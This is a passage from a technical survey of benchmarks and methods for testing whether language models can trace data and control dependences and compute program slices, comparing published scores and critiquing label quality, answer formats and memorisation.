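Long inputs can lower a score for reasons unrelated to dependence. CoRe normally shows the model a whole file of up to 300 lines and names the function to analyse. When Xie and colleagues showed only the function, scores rose by up to 5.7%. Adding between 4 and 20 similar solved questions to the prompt made Claude 3.7 worse, while removing half of the standard examples made almost no difference to Claude 3.5. A tester who wants to measure dependence reasoning should show just the function and treat questions about whole files as a separate test. The tester should also print line numbers beside the code so that the model does not have to count lines.

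A language model can give different answers to the same question. The temperature setting controls how randomly the model chooses words. Xie and colleagues set it to 0 for most models, but GPT o3 and o4-mini allowed only a temperature of 1. Shahandashti and colleagues ran GPT-4o at 0.7. Running every question several times and reporting the average and the spread shows how much of a difference between models is due to chance.

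The number of programs also limits precision. If a model slices 60 out of 100 programs correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. CoRe has 12,553 questions, but they come from only 180 functions, and questions about the same function tend to be hard or easy together. The margin of error should therefore be estimated by resampling whole functions, not single questions.

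Software can score thousands of answers only if they come in a fixed format, and CoRe uses JSON. If the software cannot read an answer, it queries the model again up to three times and then marks the answer invalid. Invalid answers should count as wrong, and the tester should report how many there were, since dropping them would raise the score of a model that gives invalid answers mostly on hard questions. CoRe also limits each answer to 2,048 tokens, so a long answer could be cut off.

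The answer format needs as much care as the question. CoRe's prompt for listing information-flow sources instructs the model to write `false` if there are none, but a worked example gives an empty list. The prompt also misspells the answer field's name as "InfomationFlowSources". A strict parser could reject an answer that followed the example or corrected the spelling, so the parser should accept both forms of the empty answer and both spellings.

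CoRe takes its functions from CodeNet, a public collection of competition programs, and from a public archive of Google Code Jam solutions from 2018 to 2021. Models have probably been trained on many of these programs, though perhaps not with their dependences labelled. CoRe's questions and answers are now public too, so later models may have been trained on them.

Fresh programs are the best protection against memorised answers, and they take little effort for single functions because software can compute most of the labels. Testers can also change existing programs by swapping neighbouring statements that do not depend on each other, as He et al. do to create training examples. In the running example, swapping lines 3 and 4 changes no dependence but moves `i = 1` to line 3. The sources of line 10 become lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9, so a model that repeated the old list from memory would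 be wrong.

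## How language models score on dependence questions

Published scores for CoRe, SemBench and CodeSense seem to cover only models released in 2025 or earlier. The scores below show which questions were hard for those models, and current models may do much better.

### Scores on CoRe

Xie and colleagues tested ten models on CoRe Lite, which keeps one question for each target. Six are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each prompt defined the type of dependence, set the answer format and gave five to seven worked examples on small programs. The model answered yes or no and gave a trace for each yes. In separate questions, it listed every source of a target.

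The table shows the model with the best overall results, the model that ranked fifth on all three measures, and the weakest model. The correct trace rate appears, from the published figures, to be the share of real dependences for which the model gave a fully correct trace.

| Measure | Dependence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, yes or no | data | 88.5% | 76.9% | 63.2% |
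| | control | 92.5% | 88.8% | 70.3% |
| | information flow | 94.8% | 81.6% | 74.5% |
| | all | 91.7% | 82.1% | 68.9% |
| Correct traces | data | 90.4% | 69.3% | 39.5% |
| | control | 92.3% | 60.0% | 27.8% |
| | information flow | 68.7% | 39.9% | 16.0% |
| | all | 84.0% | 57.1% | 28.5% |
| Exact lists | data | 49.4% | 20.6% | 3.0% |
| | control | 75.7% | 51.7% | 5.4% |
| | information flow | 26.7% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
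| | all | 50.3% | 25.8% | 3.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led on traces and lists, but GPT o3 was slightly ahead on the yes/no questions, with an F1 of 92.6%.

Llama did better than guessing, although its F1 scores beat always answering yes by only about 11 points on data dependence, 5 on control dependence and 1 on information flow. Its published precision and recall imply that it recognised 76% of the real information flows and correctly rejected 63% of the false ones, a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 69% for data dependence and 68% for control dependence.

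Gemini's balanced accuracy is also nearly the same on all three types, between 92% and 94%. Both models' F1 scores rise from data dependence to information flow mainly because the share of "yes" labels rises. The three types were about equally hard for both models as yes/no questions.

The reasoning models did better as a group, by 5.2 to 31.5 points depending on the task, but there were exceptions. Claude 3.5, which is not a reasoning model, had a higher F1 on information flow than Claude 3.7, 84.1% against 81.6%. Claude 3.5 found more of the real flows, while Claude 3.7 reported about half as many false ones, and their balanced accuracy was the same, 82%. Xie and colleagues limited Claude 3.7 to 1,024 tokens of thinking, very little for a reasoning model, so its scores may understate what it could do.

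### Why traces and lists are harder

Gemini answered yes for 96% of the real information flows but gave a correct trace for only 69%. On average, fewer than 1% of the links in its information-flow traces joined unrelated points, so nearly all its wrong traces had gaps.

Weaker models produced invalid links much more often. These averaged 19% for Claude 3.5 on data dependence and 18% for DeepSeek V3 on information flow. For anyone using a model to find bugs, invalid links are worse than missing ones, because an analyst can fill in a missing link by reading the lines between its two ends, but an invalid link leads to unrelated code.

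Some gaps in information-flow traces may come from the notation. The steps of such a trace are variables, and a condition sets no variable, so it isn't a step of its own. In an example by Xie and colleagues, a single link runs from a variable, through a condition that reads it, to a variable assigned under that condition. A model has to work out how many links two or three nested conditions should have.

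Listing sources is hard for models mostly because the lists are long, and the lists for information flow are the longest. In the running program, the conditions on lines 5 and 6 control the value that line 7 gives to `s`, and the definitions on lines 2, 4, 7 and 9 feed it through data dependence. Information flow includes those four definitions and adds `n` on line 1, which reaches `s` through the loop condition. In a longer function, each condition adds the variables it reads and everything they depend on.

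The table reverses the earlier calculation of how list length lowers exact match. It shows how often a model would have to find each source to get the published scores on lists of average length.

| Dependence | Average sources | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.0 | 93% | 85% |
| Data | 7.7 | 91% | 81% |
| Information flow | 17.0 | 93% | 85% |

The calculation is rough, since real lists vary in length and errors tend to cluster. Still, it suggests that length alone could explain most of Gemini's fall from 76% on control dependence to 27% on information flow. (Llama got so few lists right that the same calculation says little about it.)

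### What made the questions harder

Xie and colleagues compared scores on different kinds of function:

| Comparison | Measure | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Functions of 81–100 lines against 21–40 lines | correct traces | 8.9 to 15.8 points |
| Many conditions against few | correct traces | 24.4 to 44.6 points |
| Target affected by an early exit against not | exact lists | up to 21.7 points |
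| Source below the target against above it | F1 | up to 49.5 points |

Long functions usually have more conditions, so the effects of length and branching overlap. The effect of branching is much larger, which suggests that it matters more than length. Each extra level of nesting also adds a link to the trace, giving the model another chance to make a mistake.

Early exits create dependences that indentation doesn't show, and they also make the lists longer. Adding an early exit before line 8 of the running example gave the printed sum four more sources, lines 3, 7a, 7b and 8. Part of the drop in exactly correct lists may therefore be another effect of length.

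Claude 3.7 had the largest drop, 49.5 points, on dependences whose source appears below its target in the code. Most of these are loop-carried, such as the one from line 9 to line 7 of the running example.

F1 also depends on the share of "yes" labels, which Xie and colleagues do not report for the two groups, so the size of this fall is uncertain. The true fall might be larger, because CoRe's rules for choosing questions probably leave few "no" answers in the group with the source below the target, which would raise that group's F1.

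Scores also varied by programming language. On the full benchmark, GPT o3 gave correct data-dependence traces for 89.6% of the real dependences in C and C++, 83.2% in Java and 78.9% in Python. Most of the other models also did worst on Python, although it is among the most common languages in their training data. GPT o3's Python traces skipped more steps but contained hardly any invalid links, so dependence chains in Python may just be longer.

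Scores also depended on the form of the test. Precision rose and recall fell when models weren't asked for a trace, and showing them only the function improved their scores.

Who wrote the code may matter as well. When Gao and colleagues tested models on predicting outputs and values, the models usually did best on programs written by models of their own family. OpenAI's models scored 98.18 on programs written by OpenAI models, noticeably higher than on the others. Nobody seems to have checked whether this also holds for dependence questions, but it is a reason to be careful with benchmarks whose programs a language model wrote or rewrote.

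### Scores on SemBench

SemBench tested 16 models, from GPT-5 down to open models small enough to run on one machine. The table shows four. A variable is live if the program may still need its current value later. The overall score is the geometric mean of the six category scores, so low scores pull it down more than they would an ordinary average.

| Question type | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-Coder V2 Lite | DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B |
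|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dependence | 87.1% | 87.6% | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Function reachability | 97.8% | 76.4% | 77.8% | 14.4% |
| Dominance | 85.2% | 90.6% | 50.1% | 9.2% |
| Statements that never run | 89.1% | 91.2% | 57.4% | 15.9% |
| Loops | 65.0% | 64.5% | 68.2% | 19.0% |
| Liveness | 64.4% | 61.0% | 54.2% | 24.1% |
| Overall | 80.4% | 77.6% | 62.2% | 14.0% |

Ten of the 16 models scored below 50% overall, which is worse than guessing, probably because of the answer format. The prompt requires a reply that starts with a fixed phrase containing the answer, and the scoring software throws out ambiguous replies. The last model in the table was trained to reason before it answers, so it could easily break this rule. Its 7.8% on data dependence would be implausible if its replies were readable, because it would have to be wrong about 92% of the time when guessing gives 50%.

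The stronger models' scores are easier to believe, but the labels for data dependence and loops have the faults described earlier. GPT-5 also scored oddly low on function reachability, 21 points below GPT-5-Codex and slightly below a small open model, though the task is only to find a chain of calls from one function to another. The two versions of GPT-5 may have interpreted the question differently.

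### Does step-by-step prompting help?

The developers also tested GPT-5 on 141 questions about the hardest programs. It scored 67.8% when told to reason step by step and 69.0% when told not to. They conclude that SemBench measures a model's built-in understanding and that prompt style barely matters.

The percentages work out to 94 correct answers with the reasoning and 95 without. No category differed by more than one question, so the test could only have detected a large effect. GPT-5 is also a reasoning model, so it may still reason privately when told not to show its reasoning. Gao and colleagues saw a large gain from step-by-step prompting when they asked GPT-5 for intermediate values, so the SemBench result may not hold for other kinds of question.

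### Do these scores track the ability to write code?

If understanding dependences helps a model write programs, models that do well on SemBench should also do well on coding tests. The SemBench paper reports the rank correlation between SemBench scores and published results on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

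| SemBench score | Correlation with HumanEval (11 models) | Correlation with MBPP (10 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Function reachability | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Statements that never run | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Data dependence | 0.33 | −0.01 |

With so few models, either overall figure could easily be due to chance. Function reachability is the only category with a statistically significant correlation with both coding tests. It also had the highest correlation with MBPP, 0.82, in a smaller trial on 200 Python programs, though that trial used many of the same models.

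Label quality is a simpler explanation for why call-graph scores track coding ability more closely than data-dependence scores do than the idea that following calls matters for writing code and following values does not. A call graph is fairly easy to get right for C programs that call functions by name, but SemBench's scan for data dependences misses every loop-carried one. Wrong labels add noise, which weakens any correlation. The format problem could instead strengthen correlations, since a model that follows instructions well would tend to score higher on everything.

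### Questions about recorded runs

*CodeSense*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, tests models on what happens in a single run of a program. Its developers ran code from 744 real projects in Python, C and Java, and used debuggers and tracing tools to record values, memory addresses and execution paths. They then asked 14 models 4,483 questions. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and several small open models.

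Loop, branch and pointer questions are closely related to dependence. For the running example with an input of 4, a loop question would be how many passes the loop makes (four) or what `s` is after the second pass (2). A branch question would be whether the condition on line 6 is true in the third pass (no). Pointer questions are about whether two pointers refer to the same location, which is the alias problem from the section on calls and pointers.

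The models did well on branch and pointer questions but poorly on loop questions. The comparison is not quite fair, because branch and pointer questions have only two possible answers, while the answer to a loop question can be any number. The groups are also small, with 232 branch questions, 105 loop questions and 49 pointer questions. A model that got 40 of the 49 pointer questions right could have a true success rate from about 69% to 90%.

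Language models were much less accurate on real code than on exercises. The table compares their accuracy on CodeSense, which uses real code, with their accuracy on CruxEval, a benchmark of short functions written for testing.

| Model | CruxEval | CodeSense |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 14B | 75% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 52% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 50% | 30% |

Even when the models had to predict the result of only a single statement, they were right less than half the time in Python and less than 30% of the time in C. Library calls were the hardest statements to predict, and Boolean expressions and constants were the easiest. This limits what the drop shows about dependence, because a model could identify exactly which lines affect a value and still be unable to compute it. For example, the string a library call returns depends on what the library does, which a model can't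 learn by tracing dependences through the visible code.

Solved examples in the prompt helped a good deal, especially when they resembled the question, while step-by-step prompting made little or no difference for single statements. The models also predicted the range a value falls into more accurately than the value itself, but only when the prompt included an example of how to assign the ranges.

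### Data flow in Kotlin

In the master's thesis *Code Comprehension in LLMs* (Saarland University), Hiremath (2026) tested one small model, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, on 88 new programs in Kotlin, a language used mainly for Android apps. The programs cover 22 topics, such as sorting and recursion, at four levels of difficulty. The model had to build def-use chains, which link each definition to all the uses that depend on it. In the running program, the chain for line 4 would lead to lines 5 to 9. The model also had to name the functions called on each line, predict the output and find a backward slice.

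The model had five attempts at each task. The table shows how often at least one of them contained at least one correct element.

| Task | Plain instruction | Step by step | One worked example | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Def-use chains | 23.9% | 25.0% | 28.4% | 34.1% |
| Function calls | 25.0% | 22.7% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| Program output | 70.5% | 68.2% | 73.9% | 72.7% |
| Backward slice | 95.5% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 95.5% |

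The high figures for slices mean little because the pass mark is so low. A slice for the sum in the running program would pass if it named just one of the right lines. The figures for def-use chains are very poor even by this standard, since the model produced no correct element in five attempts on about two thirds of the programs or more.

Hiremath concludes that prompting alone is not enough for def-use chains, but the function-call results cast some doubt on this. Spotting a call on a line takes no data-flow reasoning, yet the model failed at it about as often. Both tasks required long answers in a strict JSON format. Hiremath reports incomplete or badly formed JSON and, when the prompt included a worked example, answers that repeated the example's solution. Some of the failures were probably in writing out the answer.

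Scores on def-use chains rose from 23.9% at difficulty level 1 to 33.0% at level 3, then fell to 22.7% at level 4. Across tasks, the number of lines was the most consistent predictor of errors, ahead of the number of independent paths through the code.

Before choosing these tasks, Hiremath informally tried questions on Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model from 2025, without publishing scores for these trials. The model did well on questions about how precise an analysis is, such as whether the analysis distinguishes between different calls to a procedure, but often made mistakes on def-use chains and on dividing code into basic blocks.

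### The nearest test of newer models

*ICALL-BENCH* (2026) tests 2026 models on a related skill, reasoning across procedures in compiled programs. Without tools, Claude Opus 5 solved 24 of 50 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16. With static analysis tools, they solved 81 and 72 of 100. Some of the failures without tools happened because the models reached the limit on how much text they can take in, which affected 11 of Opus 5's attempts and 7 of Sol's.

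When the two models gave a wrong answer, they had usually left something out. All 25 of Sol's wrong answers with tools omitted items without adding false ones, as did 13 of Opus 5's 17. The weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, both missed items and added false ones in 36 of its 42 wrong answers. CoRe's traces showed a similar difference between strong and weak models a year earlier.

Compiled code lacks most of the names and structure of source code, and these tasks span several procedures, so the results don't show how a model would score on CoRe's single functions. But the results suggest that in 2026 even strong models gained a lot from having an analyser do part of the tracing.

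## How language models do when asked for a slice

To produce a correct slice, a model has to classify every line of a program correctly as inside or outside it. Under exact match, one misclassified line makes the whole slice wrong, so scores depend heavily on the measure and on who determined the correct slice.

### Prompting general models

In 2024, Shahandashti and colleagues gave four models 100 Java solutions to LeetCode programming problems and asked for the line numbers in a backward slice of each. They drafted the reference slices with JavaSlicer for static slicing and Slicer4J for dynamic slicing, then checked and corrected them by hand.

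GPT-4o did best, with a dependence accuracy of 60.84% on static slicing and 59.69% on dynamic slicing. Dependence accuracy ignores extra lines. By exact match, GPT-4o got 7.33% of the static slices right and none of the dynamic ones.

Without an example in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 30.91% on static slicing, less than the much weaker Gemma-7B, which may have scored higher just by listing more lines. One solved example raised GPT-4o's score to 54.09%, so some of its earlier mistakes probably came from misunderstanding what counted as a slice.

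Two of the researchers then sorted 92 imperfect static slices by cause:

| Cause | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Conditions | keeps the `if` branch but drops an `else if` that sets the same variable |
| Loops | drops statements inside the loop |
| Method calls | drops a call that adds to a list from the slice for the list's size |
| Ambiguous code | misses part of an expression spread over several lines |
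| Complex control flow | loses track of dependences in nested loops and conditions |
| Limits of the model | cuts off long code, copies in comments or writes unreadable JSON |

Complex control flow was the most common cause of errors, with 39 cases. Errors occurred most often in declarations and assignments, with 78 cases, but these make up most of the lines in short programs.

At least one of the listed errors may not be an error. In Python, the example would look like this:

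```
for num in nums:
    total = total + num / 2
    queue.append(-num)
```

The researchers expected the slice for `queue` to include the line that updates `total`. Nothing in this loop makes `queue` depend on `total`, so a model that left the line out was right unless later code connects the two variables.

### Training a small model to imitate a slicer

Most slicers need complete code, which rules out many fragments posted on programming forums. Yadavally, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Static Program Slicing*, trained a small model called NS-Slicer to handle both complete and partial programs. Yadavally (2025), in *Neural Modeling of Reasoning About Program Behaviors*, describes how it works:

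1. GraphCodeBERT, a model with about 125 million parameters, reads the whole program and turns each token (a word, part of a word or symbol) into a list of numbers that reflects its context.
2. NS-Slicer averages the lists for the tokens of the chosen variable, and does the same for each statement.
3. A small classifier takes the variable's average and one statement's average and gives a score. The statement joins the slice if its score is above 0.5.

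For the sum on line 10 of the running program, the classifier makes nine decisions, one for each line above it. It makes none for lines below the criterion, so if the criterion were `s` on line 7, it could not include line 9, which sets the `i` that line 7 reads in the next pass. The labels also stop at the criterion, so the score does not count this omission as an error.

Yadavally trained and tested NS-Slicer on Java solutions from CodeNet, using JavaSlicer's output as the labels. The test programs solved different problems from the training programs. NS-Slicer matched 85.77% of the backward slices exactly, but only 47.53% when Yadavally trained just the classifier and left GraphCodeBERT unchanged. F1 on backward slices was roughly 97% for both partial and complete programs.

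### Restricting what a model can write

NS-Slicer selects lines from the existing program, so it cannot add code that isn't there. SliceFormer, by He and colleagues, generates the slice as text, which allows more flexible models but can introduce copying errors.

The model first gets extra training on data flow, using about a million Java and Python functions. In one exercise, it rewrites a function with some independent statements in a different order. In the other, the training software hides the places where a chosen variable's value comes from and goes to, and the model fills them in. The model then trains on slices.

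The published rule for the first exercise lets two neighbouring statements swap if no value flows between them, which ignores anti-dependences. It would therefore swap `x = a` and `a = 2`, which changes the value of `x`.

The second device restricts the output. At each step, the software gives zero probability to any token that does not appear in the input program. After each statement, it also compares the syntax tree of the slice so far with that of the whole program. Copying real statements should make the trees more alike, so the software discards an answer if the similarity falls.

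These checks reduce copying errors but don't eliminate them. The line `s = p * i` is not one of the running program's eleven lines, but the first check would allow it because all its tokens appear in the program. The second might too, because line 8 has the same structure. The checks also don't test whether a correctly copied line belongs in the slice.

The table shows exact match on CodeNet. JavaSlicer supplied the Java labels, and a version of it adapted for Python supplied the others.

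| System | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted to reason step by step | 14.00% | 13.00% |
| NS-Slicer | 85.77% | 61.25% |
| CodeT5+, trained only on slices | 87.24% | 77.24% |
| SliceFormer, built on CodeT5+ | 92.20% | 83.15% |

SliceFormer beat NS-Slicer by 6.4 points in Java and 21.9 in Python. The two devices account for about 5 of those points in Java and 6 in Python. The rest comes from CodeT5+, which was already ahead of NS-Slicer without them. He and colleagues also report a lead of more than two points in dependence accuracy, but they use 96.51% for NS-Slicer, which Yadavally reports as its share of correct decisions about statements. Yadavally reports a dependence accuracy of 98.21%, which reduces SliceFormer's lead to about half a point.

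The comparison with GPT-5 is hard to interpret. GPT-5 had only a prompt, while the other models were trained on about 30,800 Java examples of what JavaSlicer includes and leaves out. GPT-5 also took an average of 1.16 seconds per program, which leaves little time for reasoning. GPT-5 is the newest general model in any of these slicing studies, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

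### What agreement with a slicer measures

The developers of NS-Slicer and SliceFormer trained and tested both models on output from JavaSlicer, so the scores measure how well each model imitates that tool. If JavaSlicer wrongly drops a line, a model is marked right for dropping it and wrong for keeping it. JavaSlicer would score 100% on the Java test, so no model could beat it there. SliceFormer's developers say that it outperforms static slicers, but they did not test it against a traditional one.

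A model that imitates JavaSlicer is still useful if it can also slice code that JavaSlicer cannot process. *SLICET5*, the paper on an earlier version of SliceFormer, tests this by deliberately damaging the CodeNet programs. The model's exact match was 91.3% on intact programs, 91.0% without the surrounding class or method, 89.1% without semicolons and 79.1% with missing or unmatched braces. Real fragments can be incomplete in less regular ways, though, and the test did not include Joern, which also accepts code that does not compile.

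SliceT5 did much worse on unfamiliar programs. Its exact match was 14% on the 100 LeetCode programs. These programs are longer, averaging 35 lines instead of 19, and Shahandashti and colleagues had corrected their labels by hand, so the drop may not be due to unfamiliarity alone. But dependence accuracy also fell from 98% to 71%, meaning the model missed almost three in ten of the true lines, and longer programs alone would not explain that.

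### Slices labelled by people

SliceBench avoids the circularity because people wrote its labels. In *SLICEMATE*, Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built it from 2,200 Java and Python programs of 5 to 8,577 lines. For the 2,000 short programs from CodeNet, the slicing criterion was each program's last `print`. For the other 200, which came from real projects with known bugs, it was a check in a failing test.

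Pairs of annotators from a team of eight marked every statement that could affect the criterion through data dependences, control dependences or calls, and a professor settled disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.927 for the short programs and 0.893 for the real projects.

The table shows exact match for Java under three kinds of label.

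| System | CodeNet, labels from JavaSlicer | LeetCode, labels corrected by hand | SliceBench short programs, labels by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaSlicer | 100% by definition | not reported | 30.4% |
| NS-Slicer | 85.8% | 4% | 1.4% |
| SliceT5 | 91.3% | 14% | not tested |
| SliceMate | not tested | not tested | 54.1% |

JavaSlicer's slices matched the labels exactly in 30.4% of cases, but some of the others may still be correct. Chang and colleagues criticise older benchmarks for leaving out import statements, so their own labels probably include them, although no data or control dependence requires it. Another Java slicer, TypeSlicer, had an F1 of 84% but an exact match of only 0.3%, which suggests that one consistent difference in convention kept nearly every slice from matching exactly.

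NS-Slicer's 1.4% may also reflect its training. Yadavally kept only examples where the slice was smaller than the rest of the code, but the last `print` of a short program usually depends on most of the program. NS-Slicer found only 52% of the lines in the true slices.

SliceMate, Chang and colleagues' own system, divides the work among three agents that all use GPT-4o:

1. The first slices the function that contains the criterion. It then adds the code of any functions that the slice calls, and slices again until no new calls appear.
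2. The second removes lines it considers irrelevant and lists any that are missing.
3. The third adds the missing lines, copying only from the original code.

The second and third steps repeat up to five times. Without them, exact match on the short Java programs fell from 54.1% to 0.5%, while F1 fell only from 93.6% to 87.5%. So many of the repairs were probably small, such as restoring class definitions, which the checking prompt mentions.

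The short programs are complete, so traditional slicers should be able to handle them. SliceMate still had a higher F1, scoring 93.6% against JavaSlicer's 83.5% on Java and 95.5% against Joern's 76.0% on Python. Some of this lead may come from conventions such as how imports are treated.

SliceMate's lead was larger on the real projects, where its F1 in Java was 73.6%, against 44.7% for TypeSlicer and 39.2% for JavaSlicer. This comparison is less certain because a system dependence graph needs the code of the whole project, and Chang and colleagues do not report whether the slicers received that code and the libraries it uses. SliceMate exactly matched only 6% of the Java slices and 2% of the Python ones.

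SliceMate's reported accuracy on large programs was up to 63.1% higher than that of the baselines. This measure counts every line correctly left out of the slice, and the true slices average about 112 of 2,106 statements. A tool that returned an empty slice would therefore be about 95% accurate, compared with SliceMate's 94.3% in Python and 89.5% in Java.

### Filling gaps in a recorded run

Dynamic slicers often record only a program's own code, because recording libraries is slow and sometimes impossible. This can hide where a value came from:

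```
items = ["a"]
other = items
other.append("b")
print(items[1])
```

A record that leaves out the inside of `append` shows that the third line used `other`, but not that it changed the list. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as an Execution Estimator*, use a language model to fill such gaps in Java programs. Their tool, RecovSlicing, works in three steps:

1. It generates a tiny program that builds a similar object and records that program fully. With this as an example, the model infers the internal structure of the real object.
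2. It goes forward through the partial record to find other names for the same object, using fixed rules for simple cases and the model for library calls.
3. It goes backward from the line that read the value and checks each step that might have set it. It stops at the first one that did.

In the example, it would need to infer that `other` and `items` are the same list and that `append` created its second element.

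A correct answer here is the single step that last set the variable, not a whole slice. RecovSlicing got 80.3% right on 7,365 synthetic programs, which its developers built around library calls with a language model's help. It got 91.1% right on 905 programs that a model had translated from Python, with labels taken from existing dynamic slices. It got 98.3% right on Shahandashti and colleagues' 100 programs, with labels from a full recording or, where that failed, from rules of thumb.

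Errors add up over a chain of steps. If they were independent, a ten-step chain would be entirely correct 84% of the time at 98.3% accuracy per step, but only 11% of the time at 80.3%. Aliases caused particular trouble. In the synthetic programs, adding aliases and some unrelated code lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 68.5%.

Slicer4J, the main traditional baseline, did much worse, with a precision of 11.1% and a recall of 32.1% on the synthetic programs. It can run this kind of code, but the programs concentrate on values hidden inside library objects, where it is weakest. A slicer that could record everything would find these steps without a model, so RecovSlicing is most useful when full recording is impractical or a program behaves differently each time it runs. When Pei and colleagues added RecovSlicing to a tool that searches for the cause of a failure, the tool's success rate on 489 real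 Java bugs rose from 73% to 89%.

### Choosing between a model and a slicer

For a complete function that calls no unfamiliar code, a slicer is the better choice, because it can rule lines out as long as its graph is complete. A model's slice doesn't guarantee that the lines it omits are irrelevant. On SliceBench's real projects, about nine in ten of the lines SliceMate included were right, but it missed about a third of the lines that belonged in the slice. Such a slice can help a programmer look for a bug, but it cannot show that a change is safe.

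A model is more useful when a library's code is missing. It may correctly predict that `append` changes a list, while a slicer needs a handwritten summary or has to assume that the call could read or change anything it can reach. For popular libraries, a programmer could have a model draft the summary once, check it, and give it to the slicer to reuse.

For incomplete code, a model can either predict the slice or complete the program. Yadavally also developed a system that takes the second approach. GPT-4o adds the missing declarations and other context, using compiler errors to make corrections, and a tool such as Joern then finds the dependences. The model can still guess the missing code wrongly, but a person can read and check what it added.

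## Checking whether a good score comes from following dependences

A model can answer a dependence question correctly without tracing dependences. When asked whether line 7 of the example program can affect line 10, it might answer yes only because both lines contain `s`. To check for this, a tester can change the program so that the shortcut and the dependence graph give different answers.

### Shortcuts and the changes that expose them

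A model might treat nearby lines as related, match variable names, read control dependence off the indentation, look for sources only in earlier lines, or recall facts about a familiar program. The table gives one test for each of these shortcuts. Lines in the table keep their original numbers so the versions are easy to compare, but a real test should renumber them.

| Shortcut | Change to the program | Question | Answer before | Answer after |
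|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | move line 8 to just above line 6 | Can line 5 affect line 7? | yes | yes |
| Shared names | add `s = i` right after line 7, under the same condition | Can line 7 affect line 10? | yes | no |
| Indentation | add `if p > 1000: break` before line 8 | Can line 8 affect line 10? | no | yes |
| Top-to-bottom order | replace `while` with `if` on line 5 | Can line 9 affect line 7? | yes | no |
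| Recall | change line 8 to `p = p + s` | Can line 7 affect line 11? | no | yes |

Moving line 8 does not change the graph, because lines 6 and 7 neither use `p` nor set anything that line 8 reads. This is a mild test of whether a model relies on how close lines are to each other. Inserting twenty assignments to unused variables between lines 4 and 5 would test this more strongly without changing the correct answers about the original lines.

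The added `s = i` overwrites the value from line 7 before any line reads it. Line 7 becomes dead code, and the program prints the last even number instead of the sum. A model that matches names would still connect lines 7 and 10. Renaming `s` throughout the program would not catch this, because the two lines would still share a name. Renaming tests whether a model relies on what a name suggests, such as `s` for "sum". A better companion test adds `t = s` after the loop and prints `t`, so the answer stays yes although lines 7 and 10 no longer share a name.

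The early exit makes the product influence the sum, as the section on control dependence explained. A model might simply answer yes whenever it sees a `break`, so this test also needs a companion. The version below replaces the loop condition with an early exit and behaves exactly like the original:

```
5   while True:
5a      if i > n:
5b          break
6       if i % 2 == 0:
7           s = s + i
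8       p = p * i
9       i = i + 1
```

Here line 8 still cannot affect line 10. The comparison of `i` with `n` still determines whether lines 6 to 9 run, although they are no longer indented under it.

Changing `while` to `if` removes the loop without moving any line, so nothing now reads the `i` that line 9 sets. A model that looks for sources only in the lines above would be right about this version and wrong about the original. Models score lower on CoRe when a source is below its target, which suggests that some of them search this way. In the recall test, most of the program still looks like the familiar exercise, but the value that line 11 prints now depends on the sum.

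### Scoring the versions together

A model that always answers yes gets six of the table's ten answers right, but only one of the five pairs. Testers should therefore give credit only when both answers in a pair are right, which happens a quarter of the time with random guessing. They can use pairs whose correct answer changes to detect a model that overlooks the edit, and pairs whose correct answer stays the same to detect a model that wrongly changes its answer after the edit.

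Metamorphic testing is a similar method in software testing. According to *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), it checks relations between several runs of a program instead of comparing each output with a known answer. Dependence questions have known answers, so a tester can and should check both the relations and the answers, because a model can be consistently wrong.

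In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024), Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues use a score that a model could do well on without following dependences. They altered solutions to coding exercises by flipping `if` and `else` branches, swapping independent statements or renaming variables. They then cut each solution and its altered version at the same point and had ten models complete both. In one example, they had reversed a comparison, but StarCoder filled in the branches in their original order. Some of the changes led to incorrect code on more than 20% of the tasks. But the score measures how often success differs between the two versions, so a model that failed every task would get a perfect score.

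### Evidence that models rely on surface form

The problem varies widely among newer models. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, 2026) asked 14 models to predict the outputs of the short functions in CruxEval. They then rewrote the code without changing its behaviour, by swapping operands and blocks, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and inserting dead code. In separate tests, they replaced all the names with common ones from other projects, or changed only the input.

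| Model | Original | Rewritten code | New names | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 99.4% |

GPT-5.2 lost nearly as much accuracy from new inputs as from rewritten code, so the drop was not specific to rewriting. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, it got only 76% of the original questions right, the same as for new inputs. It seems to reach 99% only on the published questions in their usual prompt, as one would expect if it had memorised them. Spiess and colleagues ran the three models in the table at default settings, so GPT-5.2 may also have reasoned less than the others before answering.

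GPT-5.2 got every input right for 56% of the programs. If its errors on new inputs had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right for only about 10%. So it handled some programs reliably and others badly, which an average over all the questions does not show.

Changing names also lowers models' accuracy at type inference, which means working out what kinds of values a function takes and returns. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) compares models' accuracy on the original code and on code with rewritten names. Even the two most robust models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, kept 64% and 62% of their original accuracy.

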